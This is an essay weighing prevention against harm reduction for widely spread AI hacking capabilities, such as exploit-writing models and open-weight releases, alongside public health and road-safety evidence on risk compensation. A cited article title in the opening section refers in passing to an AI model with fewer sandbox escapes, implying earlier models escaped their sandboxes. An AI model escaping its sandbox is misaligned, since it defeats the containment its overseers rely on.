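# Harm reduction versus prevention as strategies for widely diffused AI capabilities

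## What prevention and harm reduction mean for AI

Prevention and harm reduction are two ways to deal with an AI capability that can do damage and is likely to spread. Prevention aims to stop developers from building the capability, or to stop or delay its spread from the first developer to others. Harm reduction aims to limit the damage from a capability that has already spread or is expected to spread anyway. The term "harm reduction" comes from public health, where the approach has divided drug policy since the 1980s. The choice between the two strategies in AI is most concrete for models that find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

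Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) from start to finish on its own. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave the model only to a selected group of them, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The head start was short. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and no model before Mythos Preview had completed it at all.

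In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, held it back for two weeks of security work, and then released it for anyone to download. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, the model was slightly better than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on one benchmark) and clearly worse at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on another).

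The same situation now exists with more capable models. In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Organisations have to apply for it. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. How long the restriction will matter depends on how far downloadable models lag behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older downloadable models. If the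 gap stays in that range, a downloadable equal of Mythos 5.2 will appear between about March and June 2027. Somebody has to decide how much effort to spend on lengthening the gap and how much on preparing for the time when it closes.

### Open weights and diffusion

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its servers, and users send their requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, fix a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, ban a customer, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and modify it.

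When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all of its options for controlling the model at once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can then remove the safeguards, share copies, and run them on private machines where nobody is monitoring. A developer that regrets a release can take down its download page, but it can't reach the copies. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

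The benefits of open models come from the same property. A firm can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and count on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. AISI considers these real benefits, which is one reason few people think a ban on open models would have no downsides.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer that has it to many other actors, and it can happen without open release. When GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview, the capability had diffused, but only to a second company that could also restrict access. A capability is widely diffused once so many independent actors hold it that no developer or government can take it back. Open weights bring that about quickly, though a user still needs computing power and some skill. The computing power costs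 fairly little. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Whether prevention can still work also depends on the level of capability in question. People can now download a model that comes close to what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026, but the best models have since become more capable. Prevention may therefore no longer work for the April level but remain useful for months at the November level. The argument that "the technology is already out there" can be right about the April level without applying to the November one.

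### Where each measure acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to serious damage into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people to get into an organisation's systems.

Development occurs when a developer builds a general-purpose model that happens to write convincing messages. Diffusion follows when the model becomes available to users, including a cybercriminal. He uses it to automatically write and send spear-phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if one of the messages works and he gets into sensitive files. The impact may be much larger and come much later. For example, he might sell the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon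 or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

A different kind of intervention comes just before each stage. Development interventions change what developers build. A company can decide against building a dangerous capability, or train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write the criminal's messages. Diffusion interventions change who gets access and on what terms. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to gradually larger groups. It can also offer the model only through its own interface and cut off customers it catches phishing. Bernardi and colleagues call both kinds capability-modifying, and together they make up prevention. Both can fail even when no one decides to abandon them. For example, Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

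The remaining three kinds leave the model and its spread unchanged. The paper calls them adaptation, which is what harm reduction means for AI.

Avoidance comes before use and makes the harmful act harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state can threaten phishers with punishment. Although a prison sentence comes long after the crime, the paper counts it as avoidance because the threat of it deters. Defence lowers the chance that phishing messages succeed once they are sent. The company can train staff, give them software that warns of suspect emails, and limit sensitive files to a very small number of people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy begins once the criminal is inside the company's systems. If the company has planted false documents on its servers, the buyer cannot be sure that the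 stolen ones are real. Governments can also give staff with the relevant know-how less reason to work for the foreign buyer, since stolen documents are often of little use without people who understand them.

A real programme can act at more than one point on this chain. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was a diffusion measure, but the work defenders did in the meantime to find and repair flaws was defence, and those repairs hold whichever model an attacker later uses. Bernardi and colleagues list other defence measures against attacks on critical infrastructure, including AI systems that detect and patch vulnerabilities, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Their scheme classifies interventions but does not show that any particular one works, so evidence about effects has to come from elsewhere.

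The paper argues that work on the more advanced systems has relied too heavily on the first two stages. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to oversee ever smaller developers. Safeguards can fail, and some developers leave them out. Restrictions also hinder legitimate uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a disease. The paper draws a comparison with climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation, which receives an estimated 27% of the funding, prepares for the warming that happens anyway. It recommends adaptation as a complement to prevention and calls on societies to build resilience, which it defines as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses worked.

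People who accept this map still disagree about where to focus their effort. Supporters of strict nonproliferation want to keep the most dangerous capabilities in a few hands for as long as possible, much as states have tried to do with nuclear weapons materials. Supporters of delay followed by adaptation expect capabilities to spread and want to slow the process so that defenders have time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the same reason. Those who put resilience first would accept wide access and focus on defences. Lambert (2026) comes close to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, where he admits some nervousness but expects the software industry to patch its way through a turbulent period.

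### What public health means by harm reduction

People who inject drugs can infect each other with HIV and hepatitis B by sharing syringes. The usual policy had been to get them to stop using drugs. In the 1980s, health workers and some governments began looking for ways to help those who would not or could not stop. The best-known became needle exchange, which supplies sterile syringes without requiring anyone to give up drugs. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* traces this approach, known as harm reduction, to narcotic maintenance clinics of the early 1900s. According to *Harm reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA*, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were the first to put the modern version into practice, and the United States adopted it later, in response to AIDS. The same paper describes a persistent objection to harm reduction, that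 it condones the behaviour it makes safer.

The most careful definition of harm reduction comes from *Clearing the Smoke*, a 2001 report on tobacco by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. Its chapter *Principles of Harm Reduction* defines a harm reduction policy as one that "explicitly assumes continuation of the undesired behavior as a possibility" and aims to lower the total adverse consequences, including those that come from the continuation. The total includes harm to users and everyone else, what taxpayers spend on enforcement, and how far the state intrudes on people's lives. The calculation therefore includes the harms and expense of prevention as well as its benefits.

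The definition describes an aim, which a policy may fail to achieve. The chapter says that one usually cannot predict from theory whether a policy will reduce harm. A policy devoted entirely to abstinence might reduce harm more than any alternative. Some writers use "harm reduction" more narrowly. *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy* reserves the term for measures that reduce the harms of a behaviour without trying to make the behaviour less common.

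The psychologist Robert MacCoun's *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) distinguishes this narrower sense of harm reduction, making a risky behaviour less damaging when it happens, from two other strategies. Prevalence reduction discourages people from engaging in the behaviour, and quantity reduction encourages those who do to engage in it less often or less heavily. MacCoun argues that the three can be combined. A city can run treatment programmes, advise people to use less and hand out clean syringes in the same week. But success with one strategy may undo some of the success of another, since total harm depends on how many people engage in the behaviour, how much they do it and how much harm it does each time.

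Applying this to AI requires deciding what the "behaviour" is. If it is possession of the capability, avoidance, defence and remedy all count as harm reduction, because none of them reduces possession. If it is malicious use, only defence and remedy count, because they lower the damage per attempt. Avoidance then counts as prevalence or quantity reduction, since a measure such as hiding employees' contact details reduces the number of phishing attempts. The first definition suits a dispute about diffusion, while the second matters when asking whether protection leads anyone to take more risk, because a developer who publishes more freely and a criminal who attacks more often have different reasons.

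The idea that public health experience applies to AI is still a hypothesis. A clean syringe protects the person who takes the risk of injecting, whereas anti-phishing software protects the manufacturer from somebody else. The Institute of Medicine had a milder version of this concern about its own comparisons with tobacco, which ranged from seat belts to condoms in schools. *Principles of Harm Reduction* concedes that none of them matches tobacco exactly, and uses them to find out which features of a case affect the result. Needle exchange can serve the same purpose for AI. A finding that it did or did not increase drug use is evidence about open-weight models only to the extent that the same mechanism operates in both.

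## How protection changes behaviour

When an activity becomes safer, people may respond by taking more risk, which psychologists and economists call risk compensation. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described it as the theory that we "use up" the additional safety. Moral hazard is a related idea from insurance, where the protection shifts part of the loss to someone else without reducing the danger itself. A driver whose insurer pays for repairs, for example, has less reason to avoid a crash. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that neither response is irrational. A driver who relies on better brakes to drive faster benefits by getting home sooner.

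Some compensation is therefore unsurprising, but it defeats a safety measure only if it is large enough to cancel the benefit. That threshold can be calculated.

### The break-even increase

In 2001 MacCoun and the economist Peter Reuter put the three factors that make up total harm into a formula, which *Principles of Harm Reduction* adopts:

total harm = harm per use × uses per person × number of people

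Halving the harm per use would halve the total harm if the three factors were independent, but lower harm can increase the number of people who do the activity. Some people start because it looks less dangerous (initiation), some who would have stopped continue because they have lost a reason to stop, and some who had stopped go back (relapse). Those who never considered stopping may also do it more often. All of these responses depend on how dangerous people think the activity is, which can differ from the actual danger.

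To find the point at which the responses cancel the benefit, multiply the last two factors together to get the total number of acts, A, and let h be the harm per act. Total harm is then hA. Suppose that a protective measure lowers the harm per act by a fraction r, and that people respond by increasing the number of acts by a fraction g. Total harm becomes (1 − r)(1 + g)hA, which is more than hA only if

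g > r / (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the break-even increase in activity. If protection cuts harm per act by 20%, activity has to grow by more than 25% before total harm rises. If protection cuts harm per act by 50%, activity has to more than double, and at 90% it has to grow to more than ten times its old level. An increase of just over 2% is enough to cancel a measure that cuts harm per act by 2%, so weak protection is much easier to cancel than strong protection.

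The calculation treats the additional acts as no more harmful than the old ones, which may be wrong. *Principles of Harm Reduction* gives the example of a safer car that hardly affects older drivers but makes young ones speed much more. If the people who respond are the most dangerous to begin with, a smaller increase in activity is enough to cancel the benefit of protection. For driving, "activity" also has to include how people drive. Someone who drives the same distance faster has more crashes per mile, and g can stand for that rise.

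### Harm to other people

The formula adds up everyone's harm, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses when a measure protects only the person taking the risk. Suppose each act does harm s to the person acting and harm o to others, and protection lowers s by a fraction r but leaves o unchanged. Harm to others then goes from oA to (1 + g)oA, so any increase in activity leaves them worse off.

Total harm can still fall. If p is the share of the original harm that fell on the person acting, s/(s + o), total harm rises only if

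g > rp / (1 − rp)

This formula replaces r in the earlier one with rp, the fall in harm per act across everyone affected. The break-even increase gets smaller as a larger share of the harm falls on others.

| Fall in harm per act to the person acting | Break-even increase if that person bears all the harm | Break-even increase if others bear half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% |
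| 90% | 900% | 82% |

The last column has an upper limit, because even perfect protection for the person acting would do no good overall if activity doubled and the harm to others doubled with it. A measure that protects only others makes the person acting no safer, so he has a reason to change his behaviour only if he cares about them or expects to be held responsible for harming them.

### Peltzman's claim

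Road safety was the first field to test these ideas on a large scale. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windscreens that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them.

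The economist Sam Peltzman disagreed in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He estimated how road deaths before the rules had depended on income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors, used that relationship to project later deaths, and compared the projection with the actual number. He found no reduction in total deaths. He attributed part of the gap between this result and the engineers' figure to safety that buyers would have demanded without any law, and the rest to changes in how people drove. He found that fewer people had died inside cars, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

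Peltzman's explanation is that drivers accept some risk of injury in exchange for driving faster and more aggressively. A padded dashboard makes injury in a crash less likely, so they do more of both. Vrolix stresses that this reasoning predicts the direction of the response but not its size. Drivers might offset a tenth of the added safety or all of it. Peltzman's conclusion that the offset was "virtually complete" therefore rested on his statistics.

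Critics quickly attacked these findings. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to support a projection, with some variables chosen arbitrarily and important factors missing. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, contrasted his result with several studies in which belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. That evidence doesn't fully answer Peltzman's point, since belts can make crashes less deadly while also causing more of them. Crandall and Graham (1984) gave a better answer in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*. They repeated Peltzman's analysis with data up to 1981 and additional variables, such as car weight and the share of trucks on the road. They found signs that the rules had led to more deaths among pedestrians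 and cyclists, but far too few to outweigh the lives saved inside cars.

Air bags gave a similar result. According to *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a 1993 study by Chirinko and Harper found that they reduced deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%. Deaths among occupants fell, but deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose. Peltzman argued that protected drivers shift enough danger onto other people to cancel the gain. They probably do shift some danger, but not that much.

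### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws are a cleaner test because belts don't protect pedestrians. If a law changes how many pedestrians are killed, it must do so by changing how people drive.

Early studies of seat-belt laws found such a change. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Vrolix notes that Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the reason because other things changed at the same time. Evans and Graham (1991) estimated that seat-belt laws in the United States reduced deaths in cars by about 8%. They also found 8.7% more pedestrian deaths and 14.3% more cyclist deaths in states where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else.

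Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), pointed out that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which is a problem for some studies that compared deaths with actual belt use. Belt use and deaths can rise together even though belts cause no deaths, and a researcher who overlooks this will wrongly conclude that belts made people drive less carefully.

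Cohen and Einav separated cause from effect by using the fact that American states passed their seat belt laws in different years. A law changes how many people wear belts but presumably affects deaths in no other way, so the changes in belt use that the laws caused can be used to estimate how belts affect deaths. The data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for being unbelted raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. Each additional percentage point saved an estimated 136 lives a year. The effect on people outside cars was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Cohen and Einav ignored the problem of cause and effect, they could reproduce some of the earlier findings of compensation.

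Cohen and Einav calculated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Compensation is one possible reason for the shortfall. A simpler one is that unsafe drivers, who most need the protection, are the least likely to start wearing a belt when a law requires it, according to evidence cited in *Principles of Harm Reduction*.

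In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced the analysis of the laws and extended it to 2019. The stronger laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most estimates for people outside cars again showed no effect. But with more weight on populous states, three of four versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger.

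A small amount of compensation may therefore exist, but it would have to be much larger to matter for total deaths. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year. A 5% to 9% fall in occupant deaths means 1,750 to 3,150 fewer deaths a year. To cancel that, non-occupant deaths would have to rise by 35% to 63%, several times more than even the early studies found for pedestrians or cyclists.

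Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that two of the main methods used to study compensation cannot measure it. Experiments on test tracks remove the danger and expense that drivers respond to on real roads. Police reports cover only crashes, so they omit belted drivers who avoided one, and without those drivers for comparison, researchers cannot tell which crashes happened because drivers felt safe. These objections apply less to studies of total deaths by state, which count the result of everything drivers do. Maheshri and Winston accept that such studies can establish causes, but only for questions where laws or circumstances happened to vary in a useful way.

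Some people may also respond more strongly than an average suggests. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which habitual non-users, the people a compulsory seat belt law is supposed to change, wore a belt at the experimenter's request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later.

### Wilde's thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk. A driver who feels safer than that target speeds up or pays less attention until the difference is gone. If he is right, protection can lower the accident rate only until people notice it. A lasting reduction requires lowering the target itself, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

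Wilde's supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, then returned to their old level within about a year. Drivers seem to have been very careful until the new arrangement felt normal.

The episode shows that people respond to danger they can feel, which few dispute, but not that they always respond by just enough to offset a change in risk. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, collected evidence that they do not. Americans in 1921 were more than ten times as likely to die per mile travelled as in 1988, and when Evans wrote, rural arterial roads had over nine times the death rate of urban motorways. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour and Evans's figures are per mile, but no plausible conversion could account for differences that large. Evans also complained that defenders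 of the theory kept revising it until it made no testable predictions. If "target risk" means whatever risk people turn out to accept, no accident statistics can refute the theory.

### Which protections people respond to

Evans preferred to measure the response case by case. His formula compares the change in safety that engineers expect if nobody alters their behaviour with the change that actually occurs:

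actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

If f is 0, the measure works as designed. Between 0 and −1, people use up part of the benefit. At −1 they use up all of it, and below −1 the measure does harm. If f is positive, people become more careful and add to the benefit. Because f can take any of these values, Evans disliked the term "risk compensation", which suggests that the response always goes one way and that its cause is known.

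In his own experiment with Herman, drivers waited in a stationary car and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. The experimenters could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Full power gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of the extra margin.

Anti-lock brakes stop a car sooner on a test track, and one forecast was that they would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10% to 15%. But when researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without them, the two groups had about the same number of crashes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes seem to have taken less care on snow and ice. The crashes this caused were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still had some benefit.

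Painted pedestrian crossings had an f below −1. Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even allowing for that, a pedestrian was about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans argues that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful.

Evans contrasted these cases with others in which drivers showed no measurable response. Few drivers know whether their car doors contain reinforcing beams, and nobody drives faster because of a feature they don't know about. He also thought that people respond little to devices that make a crash less deadly but no less likely, because drivers can feel a skid, while death seems too remote to affect how they take a bend. Chirinko and Harper's air-bag study, published two years later, is evidence that this second rule doesn't always hold.

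Hedlund turned such findings into four conditions. Vrolix sets them out in detail:

- **Visibility.** People must notice the measure. Hidden door beams fail this condition, and new brakes meet it at the first junction.
- **Effect.** The measure must change how the activity feels, how hard it is, or how dangerous it seems.
- **Motivation.** People must want something that extra risk can give them, such as time or excitement.
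- **Control.** They must be free to change their behaviour. Strict enforcement of a speed limit takes away one way of using up better brakes.

Compensation is likely if all four conditions hold and unlikely if one is clearly missing, but the list cannot be used to predict how large it will be. People also differ in how they respond to protection. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* mentions research in which men rode their bicycles faster when wearing a helmet and women did not.

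A change of glassware in Scottish pubs was about as unlikely as any measure to cause compensation. Drunken customers sometimes injured each other with broken glasses, so researchers tried glasses that crumble when they break. *Principles of Harm Reduction* considers it highly unlikely that this would encourage anyone to fight. The new glass protects the potential victim, so someone who wants to hurt him has, if anything, less reason to start a fight.

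### When the protection is an illusion

People decide how much risk to take based on how much protection they think they have, which may be more than they really have. If a measure gives no protection, any extra risk people take because it reassures them increases total harm. The painted crossings were one example, and low-tar and filter cigarettes were a far more damaging one.

Tobacco companies sold low-tar and filter cigarettes with false messages about their benefits. The cigarettes looked like harm reduction because they seemed to let smokers keep smoking while taking in less of what makes smoking deadly. But a person who depends on nicotine can make up for a weaker cigarette by drawing on it harder or lighting another. According to *Principles of Harm Reduction*, these cigarettes led more people to smoke, and led smokers on average to smoke more each day. Harm per cigarette also did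 not fall as advertised, so none of the factors in the formula improved.

With this history in mind, the Institute of Medicine advised on a new generation of supposedly safer tobacco products. It gave more weight to the risk of accepting a product that does not reduce harm than to the risk of rejecting one that does. A failed measure can do widespread harm that lasts for years. If methadone, the substitute that doctors prescribe for heroin, had drawn new people into heroin use, nobody could have predicted it in the early years, and ending the programme would not have cured the people already addicted. It takes decades to learn whether a tobacco product causes fewer deaths. The Institute therefore wanted a higher standard of proof, small steps and close monitoring.

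One objection to the Institute's caution is that rejecting a good product also kills people who go on smoking ordinary cigarettes while the evidence comes in. The Institute also quotes MacCoun's summary of the research, which found little evidence that compensation causes a net increase in harm. Its preference for caution is most convincing where mistakes are slow to appear and hard to undo. Both are true of tobacco, and the Institute says none of its other examples involves such a long wait. A change of pub glasses, for instance, is easy to reverse because a city can buy the old ones again.

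### When a safer substitute backfires

Low-tar cigarettes failed because they were hardly safer. Even a product that is safer can fail, and *Harm Reduction* (Cawley and Dragone, 2023) explains why with a mathematical model. Its main examples are e-cigarettes as a substitute for smoking, and methadone and buprenorphine as substitutes for other opioids.

In the model a person chooses how much to consume of the original product, c, and of the substitute, v. He looks ahead and weighs present enjoyment against future costs. His consumption builds up two stocks, addiction (A) and damage to health (H), which change over time as follows:

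change in A = c + av − dA

change in H = c + bv + wA − kH

Here a and b are how much the substitute adds to addiction and directly to health damage, relative to the original product. Because the substitute is safer, b is less than 1. The terms dA and kH represent recovery, and wA is the additional damage that addiction does. The important assumption is that a larger stock of addiction makes the original product more rewarding. For example, heavy vaping maintains a nicotine dependence that makes the next cigarette more attractive.

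The effect of a substitute depends on three properties. It must be enjoyable enough to justify its price and risks, or nobody will use it. If people do use it, the outcome depends on how addictive it is and how well it replaces the original. For a smoker who takes up vaping, the model has three possible long-run results. If vaping is mildly addictive, he smokes less and his health improves. If it is moderately addictive, he smokes less, but the damage from vaping outweighs the benefit. If it is highly addictive, he smokes more than before and his health gets worse. The better vaping replaces smoking, the more addictive it can be before it harms his health overall.

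A non-smoker who starts vaping ends up in worse health, because the vaping doesn't replace any smoking. If vaping is highly addictive, he may also start smoking cigarettes.

Advocates and opponents of e-cigarettes can thus both be right, about different people or different products. The model does not determine who is right about a particular product, because it defines "mildly" and "highly" addictive only by the thresholds at which its results change. Cawley and Dragone cite studies in which smoking increased after the price of vaping went up, for instance through taxes. In the model, that happens only if vaping is not highly addictive. The studies therefore rule out the worst case, but they do not show whether smokers who switch end up healthier.

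The model follows one person, so judging a policy requires adding up the effects on smokers and non-smokers. The break-even formula does this roughly. Suppose vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking. A smoker who switches completely removes nine-tenths of his harm, and each non-smoker who takes up vaping adds one-tenth of a smoker's harm. Nine new vapers for every smoker who switches would cancel the gain, which is the 900% given earlier. If most smokers who vape also keep smoking, far fewer new vapers would cancel it.

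Evaluating a product too early can be misleading. In some of Cawley and Dragone's simulations, people at first use more of both the original product and the new one, and only later cut down on the original or quit. A study in the first year would make the new product look like a failure. A regulator who follows the Institute of Medicine and demands early proof might then withdraw a product that was about to work, while one who waits might let a harmful product spread.

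The risks in the model come mainly from addictive substitutes. Cawley and Dragone also consider drugs that block the effect of opioids and give no pleasure, and conclude that people who don't use opioids would have no reason to take them. Clean syringes and naloxone, which reverses an overdose, also give no pleasure, so they could increase drug use only by making the original drug seem safer.

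## Does harm reduction increase risky behaviour?

Since the early needle exchanges, researchers have studied whether harm reduction increases drug use. They can seldom run experiments. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (2026), a study of Swiss facilities where people take drugs under supervision, points out that researchers cannot withhold access for a trial. Most studies instead compare places that adopted a measure with places that adopted it later or not at all, and attribute any later difference to the measure. This method goes wrong if something else changed in the same places at the same time. In the United States, fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, entered the illegal drug supply around 2013, just as many harm reduction programmes were starting.

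### Naloxone access laws

Naloxone usually starts to reverse an overdose within two or three minutes. American pharmacists used to need a prescription for a named patient to supply it. Starting with Illinois in 2010, states passed laws that let pharmacists give it to anyone who might witness an overdose.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, used the fact that states adopted these laws at different times as a natural experiment. They found that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, with no measurable net fall in deaths. Their 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, estimated that emergency visits rose 15% and theft 30%. It also found that opioid deaths rose 14% in the Midwest, while the changes in other regions were small enough to be due to chance.

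The working paper gives two reasons why naloxone might have these effects. One is moral hazard, where people take more opioids, or stronger ones, because an overdose is less likely to kill them. The other is that people whom naloxone saves go on using drugs, and some go on stealing to pay for them. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that their estimates combine the two. That is a serious limitation, because the second requires no change in anyone's behaviour, only that naloxone keeps people alive. Emergency visits are especially ambiguous, since someone who would have died at home may now reach a hospital.

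The argument therefore depended heavily on the result for deaths. If the laws had given more people naloxone and nobody had changed their behaviour, deaths should have fallen. Since they did not, Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that riskier drug use had cancelled the benefit. But deaths would also have stayed level if the laws had done little to increase access to naloxone, and there were few figures on access. Baltimore's programme went from about 500 kits a year to 9,339 in 2016, after Maryland changed its law. Nationally, Doleac and Mukherjee had to rely on Google searches for "naloxone", which rose by 7%.

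The working paper caused an uproar. Some objections were moral, but public health researchers also argued in VUMC's *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* that poor measurement and other influences on drug use had made the results misleading. Doleac and Mukherjee replied in a short article that shares the working paper's title, *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018). They had added a control for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and had tried earlier law dates in five states where the right date was debatable. Neither change affected the results much. They also argued that the study would have found no effects if the laws had not increased access to naloxone, so the effects it did find suggest that the laws increased access.

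That argument assumes the effects are real. Alexeev (2026) disputes this in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He reports that nobody can verify the source of the 2022 study's Google data, that the study has the timing of the laws wrong, and that its tests of statistical significance are invalid. Filter, an outlet sympathetic to harm reduction, gives more detail in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*. Alexeev could not reproduce the search trends. The police data he downloaded showed almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015. In the hospital data, 15 states lacked some quarters, and the figures for ten did not match those in the original study.

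When Alexeev re-estimated the effect on emergency admissions using a triple difference, the increase disappeared. This stricter method also subtracts the change in a comparison that the laws should not have affected. Doleac and Mukherjee do not appear to have replied to him in print, and their 2018 answer covers only the complaint about dates.

Alexeev's correction removes the best evidence that the laws made drug use riskier. It does not show that the laws saved lives, because he re-estimated admissions, not deaths. Ghobadi and colleagues (2024) also found no significant change in emergency visits for overdoses after California later introduced a naloxone prescribing mandate, even though doctors prescribed much more naloxone. But doctors also prescribed fewer opioids after the mandate, which could have hidden a small increase in risk taking.

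### What changed when Narcan arrived

*Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) offers an explanation other than moral hazard for why deaths did not fall. Until 2016, a bystander with naloxone from a pharmacy usually had to draw the right dose from a vial into a syringe and inject it, which took training. Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone can use, went on sale in February 2016. The paper looks separately at laws passed before Narcan, at Narcan's arrival in states that already had such laws, and at laws passed afterwards. The death rates come from NBER's summary of the paper, *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025), and exclude deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids.

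| Change | Extra naloxone claims per 100,000 people per quarter | Deaths from non-synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Laws adopted in 2010–2015, before Narcan | 1.4 | No significant change |
| Narcan's arrival in states that already had such laws | 9.2 | 10% lower |
| Laws adopted in 2016–2019, after Narcan | 12.7 | 39% lower |

In a state of six million people, 1.4 claims per 100,000 is about 85 extra claims in three months. That is too few to prevent many deaths, and probably too few to persuade many people to take more heroin. Pharmacy claims omit the kits that charities and police forces handed out, so the true increase was larger, but the early laws still seem to have been a weak test of naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee's working paper mostly covers those early laws.

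The falls in deaths after 2016 already include the effect of any extra risks people took, so even if some users became less careful once Narcan was available, this did not cancel its benefit. Peet and colleagues also found that more people entered treatment for opioid addiction after Narcan arrived in states with access laws. Supporters had hoped that survivors would have this chance.

One dose of naloxone is often not enough to reverse a fentanyl overdose, and neither the laws nor Narcan reduced deaths from synthetic opioids. Doleac and Mukherjee had suspected that naloxone encouraged people to use fentanyl, and their working paper estimated that fentanyl deaths in the Midwest rose by 84%. If heroin users did switch to fentanyl, some of the fall in heroin deaths would reflect the switch rather than lives saved. The summary reports no such increase in fentanyl deaths, but finding that deaths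 did not fall doesn't rule out a rise.

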